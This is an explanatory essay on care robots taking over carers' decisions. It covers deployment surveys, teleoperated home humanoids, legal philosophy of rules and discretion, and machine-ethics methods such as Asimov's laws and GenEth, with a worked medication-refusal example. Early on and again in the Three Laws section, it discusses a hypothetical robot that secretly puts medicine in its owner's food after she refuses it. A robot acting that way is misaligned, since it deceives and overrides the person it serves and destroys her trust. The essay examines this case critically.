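# Robots taking decisions once made by people: can machine judgement carry human values?

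## What decisions are robots taking over, and where?

A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Factories had five million robots in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics count cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Companies and governments are now also putting robots into homes, care homes and hospitals. The people who work there follow instructions, but they also make many decisions themselves, such as whether to wake a resident who has just fallen asleep or how long to coax someone who will not eat. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers debate whether a robot could make such decisions as human values require. Software without a body, such as a chatbot, raises part of the same question, but it cannot physically lift or feed anyone.

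### A refused medicine

Sarah Fletcher, who studies automation at Cranfield University in England, set out a case in The London Economic involving a care robot, which helps look after people who are old, ill, disabled or very young. The robot's owner decides to stop taking her pills because she is worried about their side effects, but according to the drug's instructions, stopping will harm her. The robot can respect her wishes and wait to see what happens, press her to take the pills by dwelling on the dangers, or get the medicine into her without her knowledge, in food or drink or by catching her off guard. Fletcher thinks a robot that put preventing harm first would medicate the owner covertly, and she asks whether the owner would ever trust it again.

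A human carer in the same kitchen would probably start by asking what the side effect is, since fainting on the stairs is more serious than a dry mouth. She would ask what the pills are for, because missing a day of some drugs can put a patient in hospital. She would try to tell whether the owner understands what stopping would do, and whether the owner has wanted to stop for weeks or only since a bad night. She would also consider the later effects of hiding the medicine, since someone who finds a crushed tablet in her soup may stop eating soup. She might well think of an option that Fletcher does not list, such as ringing the pharmacist about a lower dose.

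The carer has *discretion*, the freedom a role gives someone to choose among permitted actions when no instruction settles the case. Her instructions give the hour for the pills but don't cover a refusal. She uses *judgement* when she works out what matters in this case and how much, and chooses accordingly. She weighs *values*, the things people hold to be worth protecting or pursuing. Here the owner's health conflicts with the owner's right to decide about her own body and life, which medical ethics calls patient autonomy. The kitchen is a *humane setting*, a place whose purpose is the good of the people in it, like a care home, a hospital ward or a school. A warehouse has a different purpose, and a robot's wrong priorities there usually cause only a late delivery.

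### Degrees of delegation

People can hand part of a decision to a robot. At the lowest level of delegation, the robot only supplies information, as when it detects that a resident has fallen and alerts a member of staff, who decides what to do.

Robots at the next level recommend an action, which a person can accept or refuse. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in a flat in Durham, New Hampshire. Several times a day it rolls towards Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. It asks whether he wants to exercise now and tells him to answer yes or no. If he agrees, its screen plays a workout video.

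A robot may also act unless a person objects. For example, it might announce each morning that it is about to open the curtains, then open them if no one protests. At the highest degree, the robot acts alone. In September 2026, a developer in Seoul showed a bed that automatically shifts the patient's posture to prevent pressure sores, according to The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026). If the patient is asleep, they have no chance to object.

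In the case of the refused pills, the robot at the lowest degree of the scale tells the owner's daughter about the missed dose. At the next two degrees it urges the owner to take the pill, or rings the surgery unless she says no. At the highest it hides the tablet in her food. The lowest degree is not always the least harmful, since the owner may mind the call to her daughter more than any amount of urging. The chance to object protects only people who can understand the robot's announcement and answer in time, so for a resident with advanced dementia it may be no different from the robot acting alone. The law partly determines how far along the scale a provider may go with a given decision.

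### The shortage of carers

Governments mostly justify care robots by pointing to a shortage of care workers. According to the Japanese Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a briefing on care technology policy, Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and will need about 2.72 million in fiscal 2040, an increase of 570,000. The 2040 figure is the sum of the prefectures' estimates of how many workers they will need, not a forecast of unfilled posts.

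Many nursing home posts in Japan are already vacant. *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026), a survey of nursing home operators for a public agency that lends to care providers, found that 64.0% of homes reported too few staff. That share had fallen by five percentage points in a year, but the average shortage had grown by 1.9 people to 5.5.

South Korea's government cites a projection that the country could be short 990,000 care workers by 2043, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea turns to AI, robots to tackle looming care worker shortage*. In the country's long-term care facilities, 63% of staff are in their sixties or older.

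A shortage of carers is a reason to want more help, but not necessarily to let robots make decisions. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a carer who is absent cannot use her discretion. Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, writes in *Expert Comment* that people who receive care want human contact and control over their own lives. She warns that they may lose access to human support if policymakers treat technology as the answer to the shortage without also funding human carers.

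### Care homes

Japan has subsidised care technology for more than a decade. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026) reports the findings of a survey of care services that ran from September to November 2025. The survey groups devices by purpose, so many of them are sensors or lifts rather than robots in the strict sense.

| Device for | Residential services that have it | Home-visit services that have it |
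|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 2.2% |
| Transfer (bed to wheelchair and the like) | 15.8% | 2.4% |
| Moving about | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Communication | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Toileting | 2.2% | 0.3% |

Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports a separate survey by Japan's Care Work Foundation, which asked about daily use instead of ownership. In residential homes, the rate of daily use was 66.7% for bed sensors and 9.1% for transfer aids. Across all types of service, it was 1.0% for robots that converse with residents. The samples differ, but both surveys found sensors to be far more common than machines that move people.

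Public money does not explain this order, since the state reimburses up to 1 million yen for a transfer or bathing robot and only 300,000 yen for other devices. Price explains some of it, as the average bathing device costs about 3.3 million yen and the average monitor about 250,000. But price does not explain the position of transfer aids, which cost about 570,000 yen on average, well under the ceiling. Rates of disuse are more informative here. The ministry reports that 18.7% of the services that acquired a transfer aid no longer use it, compared with 1.8% for monitors.

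Monitors have changed who decides what at night, even though they only inform staff. Among 2,705 services that use them, 40.4% told the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare that they had replaced fixed rounds with visits based on the resident's condition, and 35.8% had made rounds less frequent. Only 3.3% had cut the number of night staff. The ministry deliberately added services that claim payments tied to such technology, so these shares may be too high. On a fixed round, the carer checks every resident herself. When she visits only the residents the system flags, the alert threshold determines whom she sees, and whoever chose it has taken over part of her discretion. Residents may benefit. Of the services that claim the payment for raising productivity, 19.0% said that residents slept better and 22.3% reported fewer accidents and near misses, though these are the services' own impressions.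 Korea plans the same change for its care facilities, where staff now make rounds every two hours.

Elsewhere, robots in care homes mostly talk, entertain and carry things. Social robots in some German homes chat with residents and remind them to take their medicine, according to Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026). Li, Chen and Yu (2026) saw robots recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess at Shenzhen Nursing Home in China, as they describe in *How large is China's companion robot market?*, a report for the state-run Global Times. Delo's *Robot lahko dviguje tovor, ne more pa nadomestiti človeške topline* reports that four Slovenian homes are introducing robots. Such robots move laundry and meal trays, which leaves staff more time to help residents eat.

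The Dutch experience with SARA, a social robot that plays music, videos and games, shows how hard it is to measure the benefit. One care organisation, tanteLouise, wants fifty of them by 2030. ICT&health's *Collectieve kennisontwikkeling* reports that another, Zorggroep Elde Maasduinen, took part in a scientific study and found some effect on calm and well-being, but only minimal differences between the groups. Its director, Miranda de Vries, blames the method, because the study gave every resident the same treatment, whereas in daily use one resident calms down to the Rolling Stones and another to the Dutch singer Jan Smit. She may be right, though the follow-up study was smaller and done by one of the organisation's own employees. If she is, much of SARA's value comes from someone who knows the resident well enough to choose the right music.

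### Hospitals and private homes

Hospitals use robots mainly as porters. These robots choose routes and avoid obstacles, but they make almost no decisions about patients. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses Relay Robotics machines to carry specimens, medicines and equipment, and Hancock Health in Indiana has extended its specimen robots to an outpatient site, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. A medical assistant at Hancock used to walk to the laboratory 10 to 15 times a day, which took at least 90 minutes. On 30 September 2026, NEURA Robotics launched a robot that moves empty hospital beds. The company projects that each robot will free more than 1,300 staff hours a year, but no hospital has yet confirmed this figure.

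The next generation of robots would decide a little more. Müller, in *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*, describes how the Charité hospital in Berlin and its partners are adapting a robot called Workerbot9. The robot is meant to check by camera which supplies a ward lacks, open the cupboards to fetch what is missing, and read stories to patients between errands.

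Most robots for private homes are still on trial or on order. The Stretch 4 in New Hampshire is part of a university pilot and reminds Marquis to eat lunch, drink water and take his medicine. His wife turned to robots because the couple could not recruit enough home carers. Korea plans to test sensors, wearable devices and AI speakers in 400 households through 2027, and to bring mobile care robots into homes only after 2030. The American company Figure says its humanoids completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. These are Figure's own results, and robots that leave nearly half their chores unfinished are some way from being able to look after people.

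### What robots cannot yet be trusted to do

Robots are regularly used to monitor people, remind them of things, fetch items and hold simple conversations, but not to lift, wash or dress people without a carer present. In The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), two researchers at Cardiff University write that the companion systems now on trial in Britain cannot help someone up after a fall, wash them or dress them. The devices on show in Seoul included a portable feeding unit and a capsule-like shower chair for bedridden patients, but the chair only reduces the physical strain on nurses, who remain in charge. In research projects described in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), a Cornell group has kept a feeding robot in a home for a month, and a group at Waseda University in Japan is working on humanoids that turn and dress people.

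In a survey of 115 Korean nursing-home workers, the greatest demand was for robots that help move residents. Among 104 older Koreans living at home, the greatest demand was for safety checks in the bathroom, while 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit them. The samples are small, but they suggest that many older people would be uneasy about the kind of robot care staff most want.

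### When the robot is a person at a distance

People make some of the decisions that robots appear to make. The clearest example is NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X. The full title of Merritt (2026), *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, includes the words "still needs help". According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X produces NEO in California and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026. NEO is meant to do basic chores by itself. For anything it has not learned, the owner can book a session with an "expert", a 1X employee in the United States who sees through the robot's cameras and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the owner must schedule the expert and let them in by voice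 or phone, and can mark rooms as out of bounds. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control.

Without the lights, a bystander could easily mistake the operator's judgement for the robot's. At one of its first press trials, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, with a person steering it throughout. Abdullahi notes in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* that helping old or disabled people is a later aim, which 1X admits it is still refining. If the owner refused their pills while NEO was under remote control, an employee who had perhaps never seen them before would have to decide whether to respect the refusal, pressure them or deceive them. The remote sessions also train the robot's AI model, so how an operator handles one household may shape what the robot later does by itself in another.

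## How does judgement differ from the rule-following of a simple device?

A thermostat that keeps a bedroom at about 20 degrees can work by a very short rule:

- if the temperature is below 19 degrees, turn the heat on;
- if the temperature is above 21 degrees, turn the heat off;
- otherwise, leave the heat as it is.

The gap between the two numbers stops the heating from switching on and off every few seconds. The rule covers every case the thermostat can meet, because its one sensor measures only temperature, and every temperature falls under one of the three lines. This is *rule-following*, which means producing an action from conditions someone stated in advance. A resident with a fever may want the room cooler, and one who has just bathed may want it warmer, but neither fact can change what the thermostat does.

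An automatic pill dispenser follows a slightly longer rule. At 8:00 it releases the morning's pills into a tray. If the pills are still there at 8:30, it sounds an alarm. The dispenser needs only a clock and a sensor in the tray, and it works well for an owner who is merely forgetful.

An owner who refuses her medicine because she fears the side effects is a harder case. She looks at the pills at 8:00 and leaves them, and the alarm goes off at 8:30, just as it would have if she had overslept.

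| What has happened by 8:30 | Tray | Dispenser | What a carer would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She swallowed the pills | Empty | Silent | Nothing |
| She threw the pills away | Empty | Silent | Ask her why |
| She overslept | Full | Alarm | Wake her, or let her sleep if the dose can wait |
| She fell in the bathroom | Full | Alarm | Help her and call a doctor |
| She refuses because the pills make her dizzy | Full | Alarm | Ask about the dizziness and ring the pharmacist |

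The dispenser cannot register the facts a carer would ask about, such as what the pills are for and whether the owner understands the risk. It cannot even register whether anyone takes the pills it releases. The computer scientist John McCarthy describes a similar problem with his heating in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The upstairs of his house was too hot, although both thermostats were working. A valve had stuck, so hot water kept flowing after the controller's signal to shut it off, and nothing in the system could detect the failure.

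### Why more rules do not close the gap

An engineer could improve a pill dispenser by adding sensors and rules. With a camera, it might distinguish a refusal from a fall. With a list of the drugs that are dangerous to miss, it could ring the surgery if the owner refuses one of them. But someone still has to define a refusal. The owner might say "later", swallow three pills out of four, or ask to speak to her son first. Each of these resembles a refusal, and whoever wrote the rule may not have thought of any of them.

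The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of this difficulty in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is less clear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concludes that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case but lack others. Nobody can deduce the answer from the rule in these cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies.

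*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), calls this feature of rules their *open texture* and explains why even a very careful rule-maker cannot remove it. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not imagine. The people who made the park rule preferred quiet to cars, but they never asked whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of a child in an electric toy car, so there is no earlier decision to look up. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but do not end it, because they also consist of general words. Hart adds that if the world had a finite number of features, and people knew all the ways these could combine, they could settle every case beforehand. A thermostat's rule works so well because it only has to deal with temperature.

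A rule-maker can also remove the doubt by choosing a few features of the plain case and applying the rule to anything that has them, whatever else is true of it. Hart thinks this makes the rule more predictable but means settling "in the dark" cases that nobody has yet seen. The dispenser's designer did this. In the plain case, an owner who has taken her pills leaves an empty tray. The designer made the empty tray the only test of whether she has taken them, so an owner who puts her pills in the bin also passes.

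Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought that even the core was less secure than Hart supposed. His reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), describes a military truck in perfect working order that people want to set up in the park as a memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, yet Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. A defender of Hart can answer that the rule does cover the truck and that the authorities should make an exception. A machine faces much the same difficulty on either view, because making the exception requires knowing the rule's purpose and seeing that this case does not threaten it. If a care home closes its doors to visitors at eight and a dying resident's daughter arrives at nine, a good night nurse lets her in, even though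 no word in the rule is vague.

### Weak and strong discretion

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Model of Rules* (1967), distinguished several senses of discretion. In one *weak* sense, an official has discretion when standards bind her but she cannot apply them mechanically. In his example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to work out who they are, and he can get it wrong. Dworkin also calls discretion weak when nobody can overrule the official's decision. An official has discretion in the *strong* sense when the authority has set no standard for the choice, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men. Others may still criticise the sergeant for choosing stupidly or spitefully, but they cannot accuse him of disobeying.

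A carer who chooses the music at lunch has something close to strong discretion. A robot with strong discretion could choose at random among the permitted actions without violating any standard. When the owner refuses her pills, the carer has only weak discretion, because the carer still has duties to protect the owner's health and respect her autonomy, and some possible responses are wrong. A robot in the carer's place would have to find a defensible answer that nobody has written down for it.

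Hart and Dworkin disagreed about which kind of discretion judges have in hard cases. Hart wrote that a decision in the penumbra is in effect a choice, though the person who makes it can give reasons. He said that officials who must define something like a "fair rate" should look for a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests, not a single correct answer. Dworkin held that legal principles continue to bind the judge after the rules run out. Some decisions are indefensible on both views, but the views lead to different ways of marking a robot's answers. If Hart's account fits care work, two conscientious carers can treat the same refusal differently and both do well, so an examiner should accept a range of answers. If Dworkin's account fits, at least one of the carers has probably made a mistake.

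### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines, including software, by how ethics enters into what they do.

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's examples include a watch that helps its owner arrive on time and the robotic camel jockeys that reduce the use of child riders in Qatar. The bedroom thermostat is also an ethical impact agent. In an *implicit ethical agent*, the designer has built in some protection, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks that the customer has the money and pays out the right amount, and a cockpit device warns pilots that the ground is near. The pill dispenser is an implicit ethical agent if its designer made it lock away the later doses.

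An *explicit ethical agent* can identify what matters ethically in many situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. In 2009, Moor thought sophisticated ones existed only in fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's robots with their three laws. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a real robot, at least a modest candidate, that uses an internal simulation to estimate the consequences of its actions. A *full ethical agent* makes such decisions and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Moor gives a normal adult human as an example, but no device.

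Judgement begins with explicit ethical agents, because the designers of simpler machines have already done all the weighing. The designers' decisions can go out of date even if the machine doesn't change. Moor imagines a program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It does good until the end of 1999 and harm afterwards, because 2000 looks earlier than 1999. Similarly, a medicine dispenser filled on Sunday will keep releasing the old dose after a doctor changes the prescription on Tuesday.

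Moor proposed testing explicit agents much as people test one another, by comparing their decisions with human ones or by asking them for justifications. He preferred justifications because people often disagree about the right decision. He also warned that competence alone does not settle whether a robot should decide. A robot might be able to choose a woman's next meal, but she might still have good reason to prefer choosing it herself.

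### Whether a neural network only follows a program

Many newer robots contain neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these values by working through examples. A sceptic can say that a care robot with a neural network still differs from a thermostat only in having more parts, because its chip multiplies and adds exactly as its instructions dictate.

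The sceptic is right about the chip. But the dispenser fails the refusing owner because its designer wrote down one condition, pills in the tray at 8:30, and attached one action to it, not because a mechanism drives it. For a network that learns to recognise distress in a face, the designers write the training procedure and choose the examples. The link between the face and the robot's response comes out of the training, not from a condition someone wrote. McCarthy (1983) writes in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* that a computer obeys only its machine language, but a program running on it may obey programs in a completely different language. A true description of the lower level may therefore be a poor guide to what happens above it.

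The sceptic's argument would also apply to people. If the brain follows the laws of physics, so do the processes behind a carer's decision about the pills, yet nobody would say that she had applied a rule like the dispenser's. Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers*, imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker dialling the phone to order 500 shares. He argues that they would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

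This shows only that a neural network *could* do more than a dispenser. An engineer might train a network on the tray sensor alone and get the dispenser's rule in a different form. A network with a camera has more information, but it may have learned to respond to the wrong things, such as the brightness of the room, and its designers cannot simply read the conditions it uses. A better complaint for the sceptic would be that anyone can inspect a written rule before relying on it.

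### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

If having a program does not distinguish the carer from the dispenser, having a mind might. The carer believes that the owner is frightened, and the dispenser surely believes nothing. McCarthy and Dennett both used the example of a thermostat to explain why they doubted that things with beliefs can be so sharply divided from things without them.

McCarthy's thermostat can believe only that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK. McCarthy admitted that engineers understand thermostats perfectly well without such language, and that he defended it partly to provoke people who considered it sloppy. He later compared the thermostat with the number one. People who only counted single objects would not need numbers, but a theory of numbers has to include one, and a theory of machine beliefs should likewise include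 its simplest case. A stone, he added, would be zero. The thermostat has no belief about whether the heat is on, and it does not know that it is a thermostat. McCarthy also saw no need to say that it understands the concept of "too cold", since the phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

He talked this way for practical reasons. Even a programmer with a complete listing of a program usually cannot observe its state at a given moment. If a shared computer will not run someone's job, the quickest accurate explanation may be that the system wrongly believes the user has no computing time left. The programmer can then look for the source of that belief.

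Taking what Dennett calls the *intentional stance* towards something means predicting what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If this reliably works, he says, the thing is a believer, and there is nothing more to being one. He rules out a lectern because describing it as wanting to stay where it is predicts nothing that people did not already know.

The thermostat only just passes Dennett's test. Its mechanism has so little to do with heat in particular that an engineer could use it to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines adding to it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography for it to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. He also lets it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do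 fewer other jobs without internal changes, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and about this very room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which real representation of the world begins. He places household robots between the fancier thermostats and ourselves, but insists that the differences of degree are so enormous that understanding a simple system helps very little in understanding a complex one.

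*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter condition for attributing wants and beliefs. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just that range of behaviour, but saying that the animal wants food does, which justifies the attribution. A thermostat seems to fail this condition because one mechanism explains every switch it makes.

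Judgement differs from simple rule-following in degree, but the difference can be tested by changing a fact that ought to matter and seeing whether the action changes. Suppose the owner of a pill dispenser refuses a pill because it causes a dry mouth. If the side effect were fainting on the stairs instead, a carer would respond differently, but the dispenser would sound the same alarm. Judgement requires many such facts to affect the action, and the weight of each has to depend on the rest of the case. A dry mouth may be a good enough reason to stop taking a vitamin but a poor reason to stop taking a heart drug. A robot might show much of this ability before anyone had settled whether it understands what it is doing. It might also respond to facts that should make no difference, such as how politely the owner refuses.

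### The case for rules

People also respond to facts that should make no difference, and they often disagree when the facts are the same. The best-known evidence comes from courts. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, gave fifty American federal judges identical reports on twenty offenders and asked what sentences they would impose. In sixteen of the twenty cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the offender at all. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years with no fine to twenty years with a fine of $65,000. The judges worked only from written reports and their answers sent nobody to prison, so they may have taken less care than they would in court. Even so, it is hard to believe that three years and twenty years were both fair sentences for the same offender.

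Congress responded to this kind of disparity by creating binding sentencing guidelines, which took effect in late 1987 and set a fairly narrow range of sentences for each combination of offence and criminal record. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, studied the effect on real sentences. Because the courts assigned cases more or less at random, judges in the same courthouse should have received similar mixes of offenders over time. The expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months, or about 17%, in 1986 and 1987 to 3.9 months, or about 11%, between 1988 and 1993. The guidelines seem to have made sentencing more consistent, though much of the disparity remained.

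Consistency can also be harsh. In 2004 a federal judge in Utah, Paul Cassell, had to sentence Weldon Angelos, a 24-year-old first offender who had sold marijuana while he had a gun. Laws setting minimum terms for gun offences required 55 years. Cassell called the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational", but imposed it because he concluded that the law gave him no choice. He could see what was different about the case but could not act on it, whereas a simple device such as a pill dispenser cannot detect such a difference at all.

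Hart's chapter suggests that rules work well where one feature of an act almost always outweighs everything else, as with killing. They also work well where people need a common arrangement and it hardly matters which, as with the side of the road they drive on. A rule that a dispenser must never release two days' doses together resembles the rule against killing. For most drugs, a rule that breakfast pills are released at 8:00 is more like the rule about which side to drive on. A carer who reconsidered these rules every morning would gain very little and might one day make a dangerous mistake.

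Responding to an owner who refuses her pills is closer to exercising what the law of negligence calls due care. Hart notes that the law cannot replace this standard with a list of precautions, because the harm a precaution can do varies so much. Stopping to look and listen normally does a driver no harm, but it may be disastrous if his passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. A robot that presses its owner to take her pills may likewise do no harm on one day and destroy her trust on another.

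Moor thought that machines might sometimes make even difficult decisions better than people. He suggested that a robotic decision-maker could have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and with less bias than the officials in charge, though he had no trial to support this. The comparison is still fair, because the alternative to a robot in a care home is often a tired person looking after too many residents, rather than the ideal carer of the philosophical examples.

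Fixed rules, however, shift discretion to the people who design them. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe this shift in Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Over time, software replaced officials in deciding most individual cases. The important choices passed to the people who designed the systems and translated the law into code, and who did not deal with the citizens concerned. The designer who set the dispenser's alarm for 8:30 made a similar choice, without knowing which owners would be asleep then and which would be making up their minds.

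## Can human values be programmed as rules or weighed duties?

The designer of a pill dispenser does all the weighing of values before the machine leaves the factory. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how robots and software could themselves behave ethically, have tried to leave some of that weighing to the machine. Before large language models became common, many did this by writing the relevant values down. Some ranked them as laws. Others had the machine score actions against a list of duties, or simulate the next few seconds and measure the danger to everyone nearby.

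### Asimov's Three Laws

The best-known ranking of rules for robots is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his short story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, remark that nobody has seriously proposed building real robots to follow these laws. They are still a useful example because many safety rules have the same form.

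A strict ranking is simple to apply. The robot compares its options on the First Law alone and discards all but the best. If several tie, it compares those on the Second Law and, if some still tie, on the Third.

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the cells that shield their station from the sun. Hours later they find Speedy running in circles around the selenium pool. Powell works out why. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law draws Speedy towards the pool only weakly. Speedy was expensive, so its makers gave it an unusually strong Third Law, which drives it away from a danger near the pool. Speedy circles at the distance where the two laws balance.

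Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls Speedy in with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 10 divided by the distance in metres. The two balance at 5 metres, so Speedy retreats if it gets closer than that and returns if it moves farther away. The engineers try to break the deadlock by adding to the danger. If that doubles the push, the balance moves to 10 metres and Speedy runs in a bigger circle, which is roughly what happens in the story. Powell finally walks out into the heat, where he will die unless Speedy rescues him, and the First Law overrides everything else.

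This deadlock could not occur under a strict ranking. Even a weak order would outrank self-protection, however deadly the danger, so Speedy would go straight to the pool. Asimov's robots give each law a strength as well as a rank, because otherwise anyone could destroy a costly machine with an idle remark. But then somebody has to decide how strong each order and each danger is, and the Three Laws provide no scale for either.

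A strict ranking also needs a scale of harm, because the First Law covers every kind of harm. Suppose an owner refuses her pills. Taking them may make her dizzy, missing them may cause a stroke, and finding one in her soup may destroy her trust. All three are harms, so the robot cannot choose between them just by putting harm before obedience. It needs to know how bad and how likely each one is. If even the slightest harm counts, the First Law settles nearly every case, and the robot may refuse a request for a second biscuit. Limiting the law to serious harm would require someone to decide which harms are serious.

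The Three Laws protect the owner's right to decide about her own body only through her power to give orders, which the robot must disobey if obeying would lead to enough harm. A robot that followed these laws might therefore medicate her secretly, as Fletcher feared, unless its makers had counted lost trust as a harm. It could explain its choice briefly by citing the highest law on which its options differed. Engineers could check that it always followed the ranking of the laws, but they could not check whether it had measured harm correctly until someone defined a correct measure.

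### Duties that ethicists help to define

The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that no fixed order of duties would fit every case. He listed several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm, and held that each one binds a person unless another duty is stronger in the circumstances. He left people to judge which duty was stronger.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to extract that judgement from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. Their early program MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma, whether a health worker should accept or challenge a mentally competent patient's refusal of a treatment that would help. They then gave a robot a principle for deciding how often to remind a patient about medicine and when to accept a refusal.

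Anderson and Anderson (2014) set out a general version of the method in *GenEth*. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and names the features that matter. Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's and records which action the ethicists prefer.

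In one of their cases, a car can take control from a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Taking control scores −1 on respect for the driver's autonomy, +1 on keeping to the speed limit and −1 on preventing harm to people. Leaving the driver alone has the opposite score on each duty. The ethicists preferred to leave the driver alone, so the program learns that a gain of 2 on autonomy and 2 on preventing harm can justify a loss of 2 on the speed limit.

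The program starts with a principle so broad that every action counts as equally good. It raises the minimum scores a preferable action needs until the principle no longer allows any choice the ethicists rejected. If one set of minimums cannot also cover every choice they approved, the program adds an alternative set. Six driving cases produced a principle with five alternative sets. Under one of them, taking control is preferable whenever it is at least one point better at preventing a collision.

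If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a feature that one case has and the other lacks, or use a finer scale. This is perhaps the most attractive part of the method, because it makes people explain a difference they had only felt.

The Andersons used alternative sets of minimums for the duties rather than a weighted sum. They had proved in earlier work that a weighted sum cannot capture how duties interact. If the weights are fixed, a point of autonomy counts the same whether the patient risks a headache or a stroke. Alternative sets of minimums allow autonomy to decide the headache case and have no effect on the stroke case.

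### One refusal in numbers

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the Andersons. An owner has refused a pill, and the robot can either call a supervisor or wait. Each number is the score for calling minus the score for waiting.

| Drug | Preventing harm | Bringing benefit | Respecting autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the owner slightly more comfortable | 0 | +2 | −2 | Wait |
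| Heart drug, dangerous to miss | +4 | +2 | −2 | Call |

A principle of the kind GenEth produces could fit both verdicts. It might count one action as at least as good as another if either of these is true:

- it is at least 1 point better at preventing harm;
- it is no more than 1 point worse for autonomy, and no more than 3 points worse at preventing harm.

For the comfort pill, the robot waits, because waiting passes the second test and calling fails both. For the heart drug, it calls, because calling passes the first test. Waiting fails both because it is 4 points worse at preventing harm.

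Suppose that missing a third drug would do moderate harm, and that calling is 2 points better at preventing it and 2 points worse for autonomy. Calling passes the first test and waiting passes the second. The principle ranks them as equal, so the robot, like Speedy, has no reason to choose one over the other. The ethicists discuss the case and decide that the robot should call. The program can be made to fit their decision by lowering the 3 in the second test to 1.

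That small change has a large effect on timing. For the Andersons' reminder robot, a doctor enters the greatest harm that a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to occur, and the scores change as time passes. Suppose that, for the heart drug, calling's advantage in preventing harm rises steadily from 0 to 4 over eight hours. Under the revised principle, the robot waits for the first two hours and then calls. Under the original one, calling and waiting would have been tied from the second hour to the sixth. The robot uses the same method to choose between reminding the owner and staying silent, and it considers a call only after she has disregarded a reminder.

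Most of the difficult work in this example came before the calculation, when someone had to judge that missing the heart drug scored −2 on preventing harm and that the call scored −1 on autonomy. The second score would be wrong if the owner liked the supervisor and dreaded her daughter finding out. Anderson and Anderson accept that time and probability affect the scores, but leave both to other parts of the robot.

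### The test against ethicists' answers

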